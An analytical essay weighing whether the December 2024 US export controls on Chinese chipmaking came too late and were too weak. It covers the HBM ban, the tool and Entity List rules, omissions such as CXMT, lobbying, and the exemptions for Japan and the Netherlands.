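# Whether the December 2024 US chip rules came too late and too weak

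## The December 2024 rules and the two charges against them

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before leaving office, the Biden administration tightened US limits on what China's chip industry may buy. It restricted sales of the fast memory that artificial intelligence (AI) processors depend on, extended controls to more chipmaking machines and software, and blacklisted 140 organisations. The main document was *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. This was the bureau's third large round of controls against Chinese chipmaking in a little over two years.

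Criticism came within a day. In *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, an interview in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed how Chinese stockpiling might already have made the rules partly obsolete. Other critics objected more to what BIS had left out after a year of bargaining with allies and industry than to the date. Defenders answer that the rules closed important gaps, above all in memory. Lateness and weakness need separate tests because a rule can have either fault without the other.

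### Processors, memory and packages

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The AI chips used in data centres combine one or more processor dies, which do the arithmetic, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. The stacks sit beside the processor dies in a single housing, or package. Each stack typically contains eight to twelve memory dies, linked by thousands of vertical connections. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, puts eight stacks in each Ascend 910C. Its Ascend line competes in China with processors from the American designer Nvidia.

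The memory matters because a processor can only work on numbers that have reached it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era controls, calls this bottleneck the "memory wall" and puts conventional memory at 25 gigabytes (GB) per second against 3,350 for modern HBM. The HBM figure is the combined speed of all the stacks in one leading processor. To write each fragment of text for a single user, the processor must read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the weights fill 70 GB, reading them once takes about a fiftieth of a second at the HBM speed and nearly three seconds at the conventional speed, and faster arithmetic would not shorten either time.

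HBM is expensive, and few companies can make it. Patel has estimated that it makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives the same share for AI chips in general. In 2023 SK Hynix of South Korea held 53 per cent of the market, Samsung 38 per cent and the American company Micron the remaining 9.

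A manufacturer needs both processor dies and memory stacks to make a chip, so whichever runs short limits its output. Each 910C package uses eight stacks, so a million stacks are enough for at most 125,000 chips, however many dies are available. Whether and when the memory ban hurt Huawei therefore depends on which of the two was scarce in China at the time.

### Printing 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet light

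Manufacturers label each generation of process, or node, with a length in nanometres (nm). The number no longer matches any one feature on the chip, but a smaller number still means denser circuits. For processors, BIS defines an "advanced node" as 16/14 nm or below.

Density depends on lithography, the step in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. For its export thresholds, BIS calculates the finest feature a machine can print by multiplying the wavelength of the light by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture of the lens (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in). For an older deep ultraviolet machine, with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, the result is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and print far finer lines in one pass. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker and the main domestic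 manufacturer of Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet machines.

SMIC works around its lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines by multipatterning, which splits one fine layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another. Taiwan's TSMC made its own early 7 nm chips this way. CSIS reports that SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and in 2023 Huawei used one in a flagship phone, the Mate 60 Pro.

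The method slows production and yields fewer working chips. Every added pass requires more coating, etching and alignment, and each step can ruin the die. If forty extra steps each ruined 1 per cent of dies, about a third of the dies would be lost. Large dies such as Ascend's suffer most, since they are more likely to contain a defect and a single one can ruin them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC's yields on its 7 nm-class processes as poor, and attributes this to immaturity, export controls and the size of the dies. SMIC already owned its lithography machines but still needed a steady supply of etching, coating and measuring equipment to make 7 nm chips, and this dependence gave the drafters in Washington an opening.

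### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales to China of the fastest AI processors and of the tools that make advanced chips. It used foreign direct product rules to extend the controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The limit on processors applied only to chips that exchanged data with one another at more than 600 GB per second, so Nvidia designed two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that did so at 400 and 300. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test, brought in a measure of computing performance per unit of die area, extended the licence requirement for processors to about forty more countries, and added further tools. It did not restrict HBM for China as a whole in either round, and Huawei kept buying its memory abroad, chiefly from Samsung.

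### What BIS issued on 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software, in addition to the controls on HBM and the additions to the blacklist.

The rules required a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, Macau or any other destination under a US arms embargo, and to companies based in those places, wherever they operated. BIS would presume approval for foreign-owned firms operating in China and denial for Chinese firms. The restriction covered Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because the Korean companies make their memory with American machines. It did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. BIS judged those chips by its 2023 performance limits, so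 Nvidia could keep selling China its reduced-performance H20 processor, which includes HBM.

BIS sorted chipmaking machines into two tiers. Those it considered useful only for advanced chips needed a licence for export to anywhere in China, and this tier now included equipment for etching the vertical channels through an HBM stack. Controls on machines that ordinary factories also use depended on the buyer and the purpose. BIS moved seven kinds of tool from the stricter tier to the milder one, including some less advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines. Several of the new entries targeted multipatterning: equipment for depositing the hard carbon masks the process needs, instruments that check the alignment of one pass with the next, and software for designing split patterns. BIS also controlled know-how that would raise a lithography machine's hourly output of wafers by more than 1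 per cent.

The rules also changed the definition of advanced memory. BIS had classed ordinary working memory (DRAM) as advanced if its line spacing was 18 nm or less, but manufacturers could get round this by stacking dies instead of shrinking them. The new tests were the area of a single memory cell and the capacity per square millimetre. HBM now counted as an advanced product, and a Chinese factory that made it fell under the controls on advanced production.

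BIS issued two new foreign direct product rules. Under the first, it claimed authority over the most advanced kinds of foreign-made tools when the seller knew they were going to China or another embargoed destination. The second covered a much longer list of tools, but only when the deal involved a company marked "Footnote 5" on the BIS blacklist. Both rules rest on the reasoning that modern chipmaking tools, such as etching machines, contain chips, and nearly every chip factory uses American equipment. BIS therefore told exporters to presume that any covered tool containing even one chip was subject to US law. CSIS observed that this logic could in principle apply to every chipmaking tool made anywhere. But BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, though not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

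**The Entity List** is a blacklist. Exports to an organisation on it need a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 names and amended 14 older entries. Most of the new names were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, such as Naura and Piotech. Others were chip factories that BIS linked to Huawei, including SwaySure and Si'En Qingdao, and three were investment companies that it accused of helping Beijing acquire foreign chip firms. Nine of the new names and seven of the old ones received the Footnote 5 mark. One of the nine was XMC, a memory maker with ambitions in HBM, but BIS also created an exception so that XMC could keep buying tools for older kinds of chip. CXMT, the other Chinese company close to producing HBM, was not on the list.

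The rules took effect on 2 December, but some had later compliance dates. The ordinary Entity List restrictions applied immediately, as did eight new "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to investigate its customer. One red flag concerned advanced factories physically linked to older ones, such as two SMIC plants joined by an overhead track that carried wafers between them. BIS set a compliance date of 31 December for HBM, the new tool categories, both foreign direct product rules and the Footnote 5 restrictions. *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives 31 December for the Entity List requirements generally, but BIS postponed only those tied to Footnote 5. Newly controlled goods already in transit on 6 January 2025 could still be delivered up to 3 February. BIS said it staggered the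 dates to give companies time to classify their products and prepare.

### The memory threshold: 2 or 3.3

Sources give two different thresholds for the HBM restriction. Both are for memory bandwidth density, the data a stack can move each second divided by the area it covers. BIS chose this ratio over plain bandwidth so that nobody could avoid the restriction by using more, smaller stacks.

BIS controlled HBM above 2 GB per second per square millimetre, and noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that level. The figure of 3.3 that CSIS gives as the start of the country-wide restriction comes from a licence exception. A company based in the United States or an allied country may ship HBM below 3.3 without applying for a licence if the designer of the finished chip buys the memory directly, the seller ships it straight to the packaging plant, no distributor handles it, and the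 finished chip stays under the performance limits for AI processors. If the plant returns finished chips to the exporter and the count of stacks is off by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy or report it.

The threshold is 2, and 3.3 is the ceiling of an exception to it. A stack covering 100 square millimetres could be exported to China under the exception if it moved 300 GB per second, which would score 3, but not if it moved 400 GB per second, which would score 4. CSIS reports that the ceiling falls between HBM2, which officials said they meant to leave available under supervision, and HBM2E, the next version. The ceiling hardly matters for a Huawei AI chip, because memory on either side of it was off limits for a processor as powerful as an Ascend.

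### The aim and the boast

BIS wrote that its new foreign direct product rules were meant "to impair the capability" of Chinese and other targets to make advanced-node chips, and that it wanted the HBM control to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". These aims are modest, and BIS has failed to meet them if China makes about as many chips, about as soon, as it would have without the rules. SMIC's continued production of 7 nm chips and Huawei's continued sales of processors don't by themselves show that this has happened.

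Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made a stronger claim for the package. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, she called the measures "the strongest controls ever enacted by the U.S." to degrade China's ability to make the most advanced chips. She also told reporters that her department had been "the most aggressive of any" in its use of export controls, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024). She was comparing her record with those of earlier administrations, and in that comparison she may well have been right. But this does not answer the critics, because even the strongest controls ever issued can come after buyers have stockpiled and can be weaker than a draft from some months before.

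### Three comparisons

The charge that the rules came too late can mean that BIS should have enforced all of them on the day it announced them, which would have removed 29 days of open buying, or that it should have issued them earlier in the year, which would have removed months. CSIS points out that Reuters reported HBM as a likely target in late July 2024, that heavy Chinese buying was under way by early August, and that CXMT had reportedly started collecting the equipment for HBM as early as February. SemiAnalysis later put the Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

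Critics who call the rules too weak compare them with the stronger drafts that BIS had before it and could have issued on the same date. Those drafts would have restricted more companies and more tools.

Neither charge is the same as asking whether the rules were better than nothing. Some invented figures make the difference plain. Say that in a given year China would have produced 1,000,000 AI chips with no December rules, 700,000 under the rules as issued, 600,000 if the same rules had come six months sooner, and 400,000 under the toughest draft. The rules then cut output by 300,000, the delay gave back 100,000, and the concessions gave back 300,000. All three statements are true together, and a critic and a defender could each pick one and feel vindicated. The only number anyone can observe is 700,000. (The two losses need not add up neatly, either. A harsher draft that leaked just as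 early would have given Chinese firms more reason to stockpile.)

The problems behind the two charges also last for different lengths of time. The benefit Huawei gets from memory hoarded during the delay is limited by the size of the hoard and ends once it has packaged the last stack. An etching machine bought before the deadline keeps processing wafers for years, as long as its owner can get parts and service. An omission, such as a company missing from the Entity List, remains useful until someone corrects it.

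No single kind of evidence covers all three comparisons. The legal texts and drafting records establish the dates and what BIS removed, so any test of the weakness charge has to start with them. But they contain no evidence of the effects on production. Trade and sales data bear mainly on the lateness charge, which a surge in the affected goods before the deadline and a slump afterwards would support. A surge alone is weak evidence because Chinese factories were also expanding for ordinary commercial reasons. CXMT, for example, reportedly went from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. If an unlisted company keeps buying freely after the deadline, that supports the weakness charge instead.

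Teardowns, in which engineers open a finished chip to identify its parts, can link an individual product to one charge or the other. Korean memory from 2024 in a processor sold in 2025 suggests stockpiling, which supports the charge that the rules came too late. Korean memory made after the ban would suggest smuggling, which is more a failure of enforcement than of timing or drafting. Chinese-made HBM is harder to interpret, because its maker may have used tools bought before the deadline or tools the rules never covered.

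SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The increase alone does not show that the rules failed, because shipments might have grown even more without them. Estimating what Huawei would have shipped without the rules requires a model. Such models rely on assumptions about dies, yields, memory stocks and smuggling, any of which could be wrong. Events through 2026 provide narrower evidence about whether Chinese memory makers used the openings that BIS left, and whether allied governments closed any of them.

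## Gaps closed, gaps left and the pressure on the drafters

The defenders' best evidence is the difference between what a Chinese company could lawfully buy on 1 December 2024 and what it could buy after the compliance dates. The largest change was in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before the rules, a Chinese designer of AI chips could order HBM from South Korea like any other component. Patel told ChinaTalk that China took about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM sales and that most of that memory went into Huawei's Ascend line. According to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the Ascend 910B used Samsung's HBM2E, a grade that no Chinese memory maker could yet produce. The ban ended the South Korean sales from 31 December, leaving Huawei with only the HBM it had in stock.

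Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, expected planes full of HBM to fly to China over the holidays, since the ban was still a month away. Patel defended the delay, saying that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E, so an immediate ban would have left the makers with stock they could not easily sell elsewhere. The delay protected the suppliers but allowed China to build a larger stockpile.

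### Tools from Malaysia, wafer bridges and front companies

American toolmakers had also been selling to China from factories abroad. Patel named Lam Research, which was expanding in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA, which were expanding in Singapore. The 2022 rules stopped "US persons" from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, but Rhodium Group describes a concern that suppliers avoided this restriction by using foreign subsidiaries run by people who were not US persons. Such a subsidiary could also argue that its machines were foreign goods. In most cases, US law applies to a foreign product only if American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value.

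CSIS gives the example of an American firm that builds a tool in Malaysia and sells it to a Malaysian distributor, who resells it to China. Before December, the parties could dispute whether US controls applied. The December rules ended that argument for the tools they cover, because a single chip inside the machine is now enough for the controls to apply.

Another gap was the "wafer bridge" between neighbouring SMIC plants. BIS had treated each factory building as a separate facility, so a supplier could equip a plant for older chips even though it was linked to an advanced one. Under the new red flag, the supplier must treat the two buildings as one unless it can show that the building it supplies does no advanced work. Rhodium Group expected this to be hard to show because foreign companies can seldom inspect Chinese factories, and it thought some suppliers would sell less out of caution.

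However, a supplier can ask BIS for an advisory opinion that clears the building. BIS usually keeps these opinions private and issues them without consulting other departments. Industry sources told CSIS that the opinions had greatly expanded lawful tool sales to China in recent years. The strength of the wafer-bridge rule therefore depends partly on decisions that outsiders cannot check.

Many controls bind only a seller who knows, or has reason to know, what the buyer intends, and front companies had exploited this. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had set up networks of shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment. BIS responded by blacklisting companies it suspected of diverting goods and by describing the warning signs in more detail. One is a new customer whose senior managers or lead engineers also work for a blacklisted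 company. Another is a distributor with no factory that orders a machine the supplier would normally customise and install for its user. A third is a request to service a tool that the supplier designed for a customer now on the Entity List.

These red flags make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance, but they only oblige the seller to investigate, and a good enough cover story can survive an investigation. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that in September 2025 BIS blacklisted Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) and at least one other firm for illegally acquiring American tools for companies on its blacklist, including SMIC and its Beijing affiliate SMIC Northern. This confirms that front companies were a real channel, but because the purchases may have come before or after the new red flags, it does not show whether the December rules narrowed that channel.

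### A memory definition that was easy to relabel

Chipmakers could get round the old 18 nm limit for DRAM by relabelling as well as by stacking. According to Patel, CXMT relabelled its 17 nm process as 18.5 nm. The new tests use properties that an engineer can measure on a finished chip. DRAM now counts as advanced if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

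The density test catches stacked dies. For example, a die that stores 16 gigabits and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the limit. Eight such dies stacked on the same footprint have a density of 1.28, more than four times the limit.

This was a better definition, but defenders of the rules should not count it as a new restriction on China's existing memory factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it did not mean to change the current effect of its controls on end users. It wanted to prevent future workarounds, above all for producing HBM.

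### How the layers work together

Rhodium Group argued that investors had misread the package as lightweight because they looked at its parts separately. An etching machine that ordinary factories also use escapes the country-wide controls, but the Footnote 5 rule covers it if the buyer is SMIC. If SMIC orders through a front company, the seller has to resolve the red flags. If the seller builds the machine in Malaysia to avoid US jurisdiction, the single-chip rule puts it back under that jurisdiction. Rhodium Group judged the controls, taken together, "potentially far-reaching and hard-hitting".

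The word "potentially" matters there because the judgement depended on Japan and the Netherlands adopting similar controls within weeks. Rhodium Group was also unimpressed by the blacklisting of so many Chinese toolmakers and their suppliers. It did not expect the loss of American suppliers to slow these companies much, because they had spent years stockpiling American components and reducing their need for them.

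### CXMT stays off the list

BIS banned foreign HBM but left CXMT, the Chinese company widely considered the most likely to produce a substitute, off the Entity List. BIS did not list CXMT's HBM subsidiary either. Allen called the decision "baffling".

A listing would have required American suppliers to get a licence for everything they sold to CXMT, including spare parts. A Footnote 5 mark would have extended this requirement to many tools built in countries without an exemption. Without either, a supplier could sell CXMT most ordinary equipment unless it knew, or had reason to know, that the factory made advanced memory. According to Patel, CXMT was Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer and was expected to spend more on memory equipment than the largest American memory company.

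Instead of a listing, BIS relied on its new control on machines that etch the vertical channels through an HBM stack. The control covers machines that can etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. BIS chose these limits to cover tools for advanced packaging but not those for older products.

This approach fails if even one adequate machine is available from another source. By December CXMT had reportedly spent months collecting HBM equipment. Industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers were advancing faster in etching and deposition, which the channels depend on, than in lithography. The lack of extreme ultraviolet machines would not hold CXMT back the way it held back SMIC. Micron was competitive in most kinds of memory without such machines, which it did not plan to use until 2025.

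CSIS also saw a risk in selling CXMT machines for making standard memory, even if each sale looked harmless on its own. Every extra standard-memory factory gives CXMT's engineers practice that they can later apply to HBM, and every foreign machine the company buys is one that Chinese suppliers do not yet have to build.

### SMIC's newer factories

The first Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020. SMIC has since built new factories, and the December rules left several of them off the list. Those plants could still receive any American technology that other rules did not ban, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes. SMIC says they make only 28 nm and older chips.

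Most machines for etching, coating, cleaning and measuring can serve both a 28 nm line and a 7 nm one, so a supplier cannot tell from an order which line a machine is for. SemiAnalysis, in a passage that CSIS quotes, accused SMIC of ordering tools for 28 nm production and then using them for 7 nm.

Patel called the changes affecting SMIC minimal, which understates what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did to the sites already listed. BIS put the Footnote 5 mark on four existing SMIC entries and told its officials to presume denial of licences for them, except for equipment used on older, 200 mm wafers. It also tightened licence reviews for seven more SMIC entries and added an SMIC research company to the list. But if SMIC can order through an unlisted plant, stricter treatment of the listed ones is much less effective.

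Factories linked to Huawei raised the same problem, since more than half remained unlisted by Patel's account. An American official told the Financial Times, which ChinaTalk quotes, that the controls focused on advanced production, and people familiar with the debate said that some of the plants were not yet operating. Patel replied that a chipmaker buys its machines long before it sells any chips. A government that waits for the chips will therefore act after the machines are installed. TSMC, he said, would spend much of 2025 equipping itself for 2 nm chips that would reach customers in 2026.

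Allen compared this with two ways of treating a suspected spy. A court presumes innocence until the prosecution proves its case, but an employer can withdraw a security clearance on suspicion alone, because the secrets may be gone by the time there is proof. He thought BIS was behaving like the court. BIS's own regulations do not require such proof. They allow it to list an organisation that poses "a significant risk" of becoming involved in harmful activity, and it listed XMC and ten Huawei-linked companies on those grounds. The law would also have allowed it to list the other factories, so leaving them out was a policy choice.

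### Shenzhen Pengjin

Officials also considered and then dropped Shenzhen Pengjin High-Tech, which makes chipmaking equipment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes. Bloomberg gives no reason.

Pengjin's omission probably matters less than CXMT's, because earlier rules already restricted some sales to Chinese toolmakers. An American company needed a licence to supply any item on the government's control list if it knew that a Chinese firm would use it to produce restricted kinds of chipmaking tool. Listing Pengjin would have extended the requirement to ordinary parts not on the control list, and applied it whatever the buyer's stated purpose. BIS did list SiCarrier, another toolmaker linked to Huawei. If the two companies work for the same customer, parts that SiCarrier can no longer buy could reach Huawei's network through Pengjin, though no public evidence shows that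 this happened.

### The exception for XMC

Oddly, BIS blacklisted and accommodated XMC on the same day. CSIS describes XMC as Huawei's main partner for making HBM. Industry sources told CSIS that it was arguably the most important of the shell companies through which its parent, YMTC, had kept buying American equipment.

The exception, called Restricted Fabrication Facility, lets suppliers send XMC certain older tools without a licence. It excludes the equipment in both of BIS's stricter tiers, including the tools added to hinder multipatterning. Suppliers also may not use the exception to maintain the most advanced machines that XMC already owns. They must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the machine is not making advanced chips. If they learn that it is, they must tell BIS within one business day. When XMC was the only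 eligible company, BIS expected 306 advance notifications a year.

CSIS objected that none of this physically prevents XMC from collecting equipment for older chips and converting it to HBM later. BIS would know from the reports where the machines were, but could not easily get them back. Suppliers to other Chinese factories would also cite the precedent to ask for the same treatment, and might get it until someone proved that a factory had broken the rules.

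Whether the exception weakened the rules depends on what they are compared with. XMC was not on the Entity List until December, so even with the exception it faced tighter controls than before, as CSIS acknowledges. But the exception was a retreat from the unusually broad listing BIS had imposed on XMC's parent in 2022.

### Subsystems

Toolmakers buy many of their machines' subsystems from specialist suppliers. Patel thought American suppliers such as Ultra Clean and MKS Instruments could still sell these subsystems to Chinese toolmakers, except listed ones such as Naura. Allen answered that US companies had been unable to help Chinese toolmakers since October 2022.

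Both had a point. The licence requirement for items that go into Chinese chipmaking tools is broad, and the Footnote 5 rule covers certain specially designed parts as well as whole machines. Two gaps remain: the sale of ordinary American parts to unlisted toolmakers and, probably larger, the sale of parts made outside the United States. The United States added Naura and the other commercial toolmakers to the Entity List without the Footnote 5 mark, so their listings did not trigger the new rule on foreign-made goods. CSIS noted that allied governments had not yet imposed comparable controls on components and thought this greatly increased the risk that China would learn to build the machines itself.

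### The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that chip factories everywhere depend on, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in etching and deposition. BIS claimed authority over tools like theirs but exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan.

The text does not make the exemption conditional on matching the December additions, although commentators described it as a reward for adopting matching controls and both governments had matched some of the earlier American ones. Any company located in one of the 33 named countries could use it from the first day, so long as it was not Chinese-owned. BIS said it chose these countries because their governments belong to international export-control agreements and "have the authority to control" important tools, but it did not require them to use that authority. A separate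 clause exempts other countries that do adopt equivalent controls, and South Korea could qualify that way. Washington's leverage was that it could later remove a country from the list, a possibility Rhodium Group mentioned in connection with Germany.

The rules are less strict for allied companies even when they ship from outside their home countries. Under the Footnote 5 rule, a Malaysian subsidiary of Lam Research needs a licence to ship almost any type of tool to SMIC, while a Malaysian subsidiary of Tokyo Electron needs one only for a single group of tools, which includes those for multipatterning. Both subsidiaries also need a licence for the most advanced tools under the other new rule.

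Servicing was a further gap. Since 2022 the US has barred American staff from maintaining equipment at advanced Chinese factories. Officials told the Washington Post that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to stop sending specialised parts containing US technology, but would not adopt the full servicing ban, which would have required them to change their laws. Rhodium Group wrote that Washington was counting on Chinese yields to fall once foreign engineers stopped maintaining complex machines. Yields could hardly fall for that reason while Dutch and Japanese engineers were still allowed into the factories.

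### From the summer draft to the final list

Press reports show that the exemption was already planned in the summer, rather than conceded in the last few weeks. On 31 July 2024 Reuters reported that the administration planned to publish a new rule in August. *U.S. Reportedly to Exempt Key Allies From China Chip Controls* (Sun, 2024) says the rule would have blocked exports from many countries to about half a dozen advanced Chinese factories. *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* (Freifeld, 2024) lists Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia among the countries affected. RTÉ's article of the same title lists Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as exempt.

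The final rule was harder on South Korea, which lost its automatic exemption. The Footnote 5 list also had 16 entries, although some are research centres or corporate parents, so the total cannot be compared directly with half a dozen factories. On these points, the four-month wait produced a somewhat tougher text.

The administration retreated in its choice of companies. It had considered blacklisting six suppliers to Huawei and knew of at least six more, according to Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals*. In December Bloomberg named four Huawei suppliers that BIS had listed and two that it had dropped, CXMT and Pengjin. These six are probably the original candidates. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* says instead that the government had considered CXMT and 11 others, which appears to combine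 the six candidates with the six that officials only knew about.

Investors welcomed both reports. ASML's shares rose 6.5 per cent on the morning of the July story. When Hawkins reported the near-final list in late November, Tokyo Electron rose by as much as 10 per cent, Screen Holdings by about 10 and Kokusai Electric by 23. An analyst at Citi described the outcome as a relief for investors who had feared worse. The jumps are decent evidence that the rules would cost toolmakers less than the market had expected. They are much weaker evidence of how much the rules would harm Huawei, since a control on HBM or on a few critical machines could hurt a Chinese chipmaker badly without much affecting Tokyo Electron's profits.

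### Who pressed for what

Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA argued for months against American restrictions on important Chinese customers unless allied governments imposed them too. Hawkins reports that their objections covered the six Huawei suppliers. They said Tokyo Electron and ASML would take the orders if only American companies had to stop selling. Those two companies meanwhile lobbied their own governments to keep their access to China.

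It is well established that the companies lobbied, but less clear how far they succeeded. Two American officials told the Washington Post that toolmakers had asked for looser controls on Huawei's factories and that the Commerce Department had been receptive, but that the White House and the State, Energy and Defense departments had rejected the idea. If they are right, the companies failed to get at least one thing they lobbied for. A third official said that lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus". All three spoke anonymously, and each had an interest in defending their own department.

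The blacklisting procedure also makes it hard to blame Commerce alone. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and changes existing entries by unanimous vote. Commerce could not have kept CXMT off the list by itself if the other departments had voted to add it, although senior officials may have settled the matter before any vote.

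Patel thought the final list showed the industry's influence. BIS had blacklisted scores of Chinese toolmakers, which compete with Lam and Applied Materials, but few of the factories that buy from those two companies. CSIS has a less cynical explanation for why BIS named the toolmakers. Doing so gave Japan and the Netherlands, which have fewer export-control staff, a clear list to work from, but that does not explain why so many factories were missing.

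The most specific story about CXMT is also the worst sourced. DigiTimes Asia, a technology publication, reported that Japan had argued forcefully against listing the company, citing people in China's chip supply chain. CSIS repeats the report but calls it unconfirmed. Silicon UK repeats a similar account from the South China Morning Post. The Japanese government declined to comment on the rules to the Washington Post.

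Japan had a motive, since Tokyo Electron was a major supplier to CXMT and China provided 45 per cent of the company's revenue in the six months from April 2024. But that does not show what Japanese officials said, and people in China's supply chain are poorly placed to know what happened in talks between Tokyo and Washington. The American toolmakers' opposition is better documented and could explain the omission without a Japanese veto, though both may have contributed.

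### Whether the United States could have acted alone

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the bargaining five days after the rules came out. She said that in setting them she had to make "damn sure" that China could not buy the same things from Japan, Korea or Europe, so the United States had to work with those countries. If a ban on American sales to CXMT only moves the orders to Tokyo Electron, China still gets its machines, American firms lose the revenue, and the United States has annoyed an ally without any benefit.

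Schneider answered that Washington did not need the allies' consent, because it could have applied the foreign direct product rule to their companies and threatened violators with fines of billions of dollars and removal from American stock exchanges. He argued that chipmaking tools depend so heavily on American technology that nobody could quickly design tools without it.

The December rules support him on the law. BIS applied its single-chip rule to South Korea, which had adopted no equivalent controls. It could have treated Japan and the Netherlands the same way by leaving them off the list of exemptions. Rhodium Group made the same observation.

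Hawkins reports that during the summer American officials warned the Japanese and Dutch governments that the United States might restrict their companies' sales directly, and that both governments regarded this as a draconian overreach. The Japan Times reports that officials floated the measure but did not pursue it. By late November both governments showed little interest in a deal with an administration that had a few weeks left. The threat failed to produce agreement, and because Washington never carried it out, nobody learned whether ASML and Tokyo Electron would have obeyed.

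Foreign toolmakers probably would have obeyed US limits on selling new machines, given how much they stood to lose in the United States. Servicing is harder to control because BIS can forbid Americans to maintain equipment in China but, as Rhodium Group notes, has no equivalent power over foreigners. A Dutch engineer who repairs a Dutch machine with Dutch parts may fall outside even a very aggressive American rule, and only the Dutch government can reliably stop the repair. Cooperation with allies also helps catch front companies, since allied customs officers see shipments that BIS does not.

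Raimondo's argument is therefore strongest on servicing and enforcement and weakest on CXMT. Listing CXMT with a Footnote 5 mark and no Japanese exemption would have directly addressed her worry about lost orders. It would also have caused a quarrel with Japan and perhaps Chinese retaliation against Japanese companies. An administration could reasonably decide against the listing for those reasons, but Raimondo was wrong to present it as impossible.

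By the same reasoning, a year of talks makes sense if the allies' agreement is indispensable and they eventually give it. But neither Japan nor the Netherlands had publicly promised to match the new controls when BIS issued them. The administration had spent months negotiating while Chinese factories bought tools, and had secured only an incomplete agreement.

### The verdicts of December 2024

Schneider gave the rules a C+, acknowledging real progress but arguing that the delay had been deeply harmful and that the rules made too many concessions to industry. Rhodium Group was more favourable, provided the allies followed. Both judgements came within weeks of publication, too early to observe the rules' effect on Chinese production. BIS was already amending and clarifying the rules in mid-January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

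Allen's verdict is the most useful because he judged the rules by more than one standard. He found them "undeniably stronger" than the October 2023 controls and welcomed the ban on HBM and the closing of the Malaysian route. But he told the Washington Post that they were weaker than they should have been. He thought it made little sense to extend American law so far over foreign machines and then leave out so many of the factories that would buy them.

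He feared that the United States had chosen the worst of the available policies. Its openly hostile intentions gave China every reason to stockpile and build its own industry, and its controls left enough openings for China to do both. He did not conclude that the controls had failed. SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands, and he thought the greatest effects were still to come. His main complaint was that Washington revised its rules about once a year, while Chinese buyers responded within weeks. He would have preferred simpler controls that BIS could issue quickly and correct often.

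## Trade and sales data on stockpiled chipmaking tools

Chinese chipmakers bought foreign equipment on a historic scale in the two years before the December 2024 rules. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, gives the fullest account of their spending. The committee obtained sales figures from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which supply 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools.

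The five companies sold China $38 billion of machines and services in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose from about a quarter to 39 per cent, partly because demand was weak elsewhere. The committee's figures imply that sales to the rest of the world fell from about $69 billion to $60 billion. According to Caixin Global (2025), China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 per cent of both ASML's and Applied Materials'. SemiAnalysis put China's share of revenue at "well above 40%" for many key suppliers.

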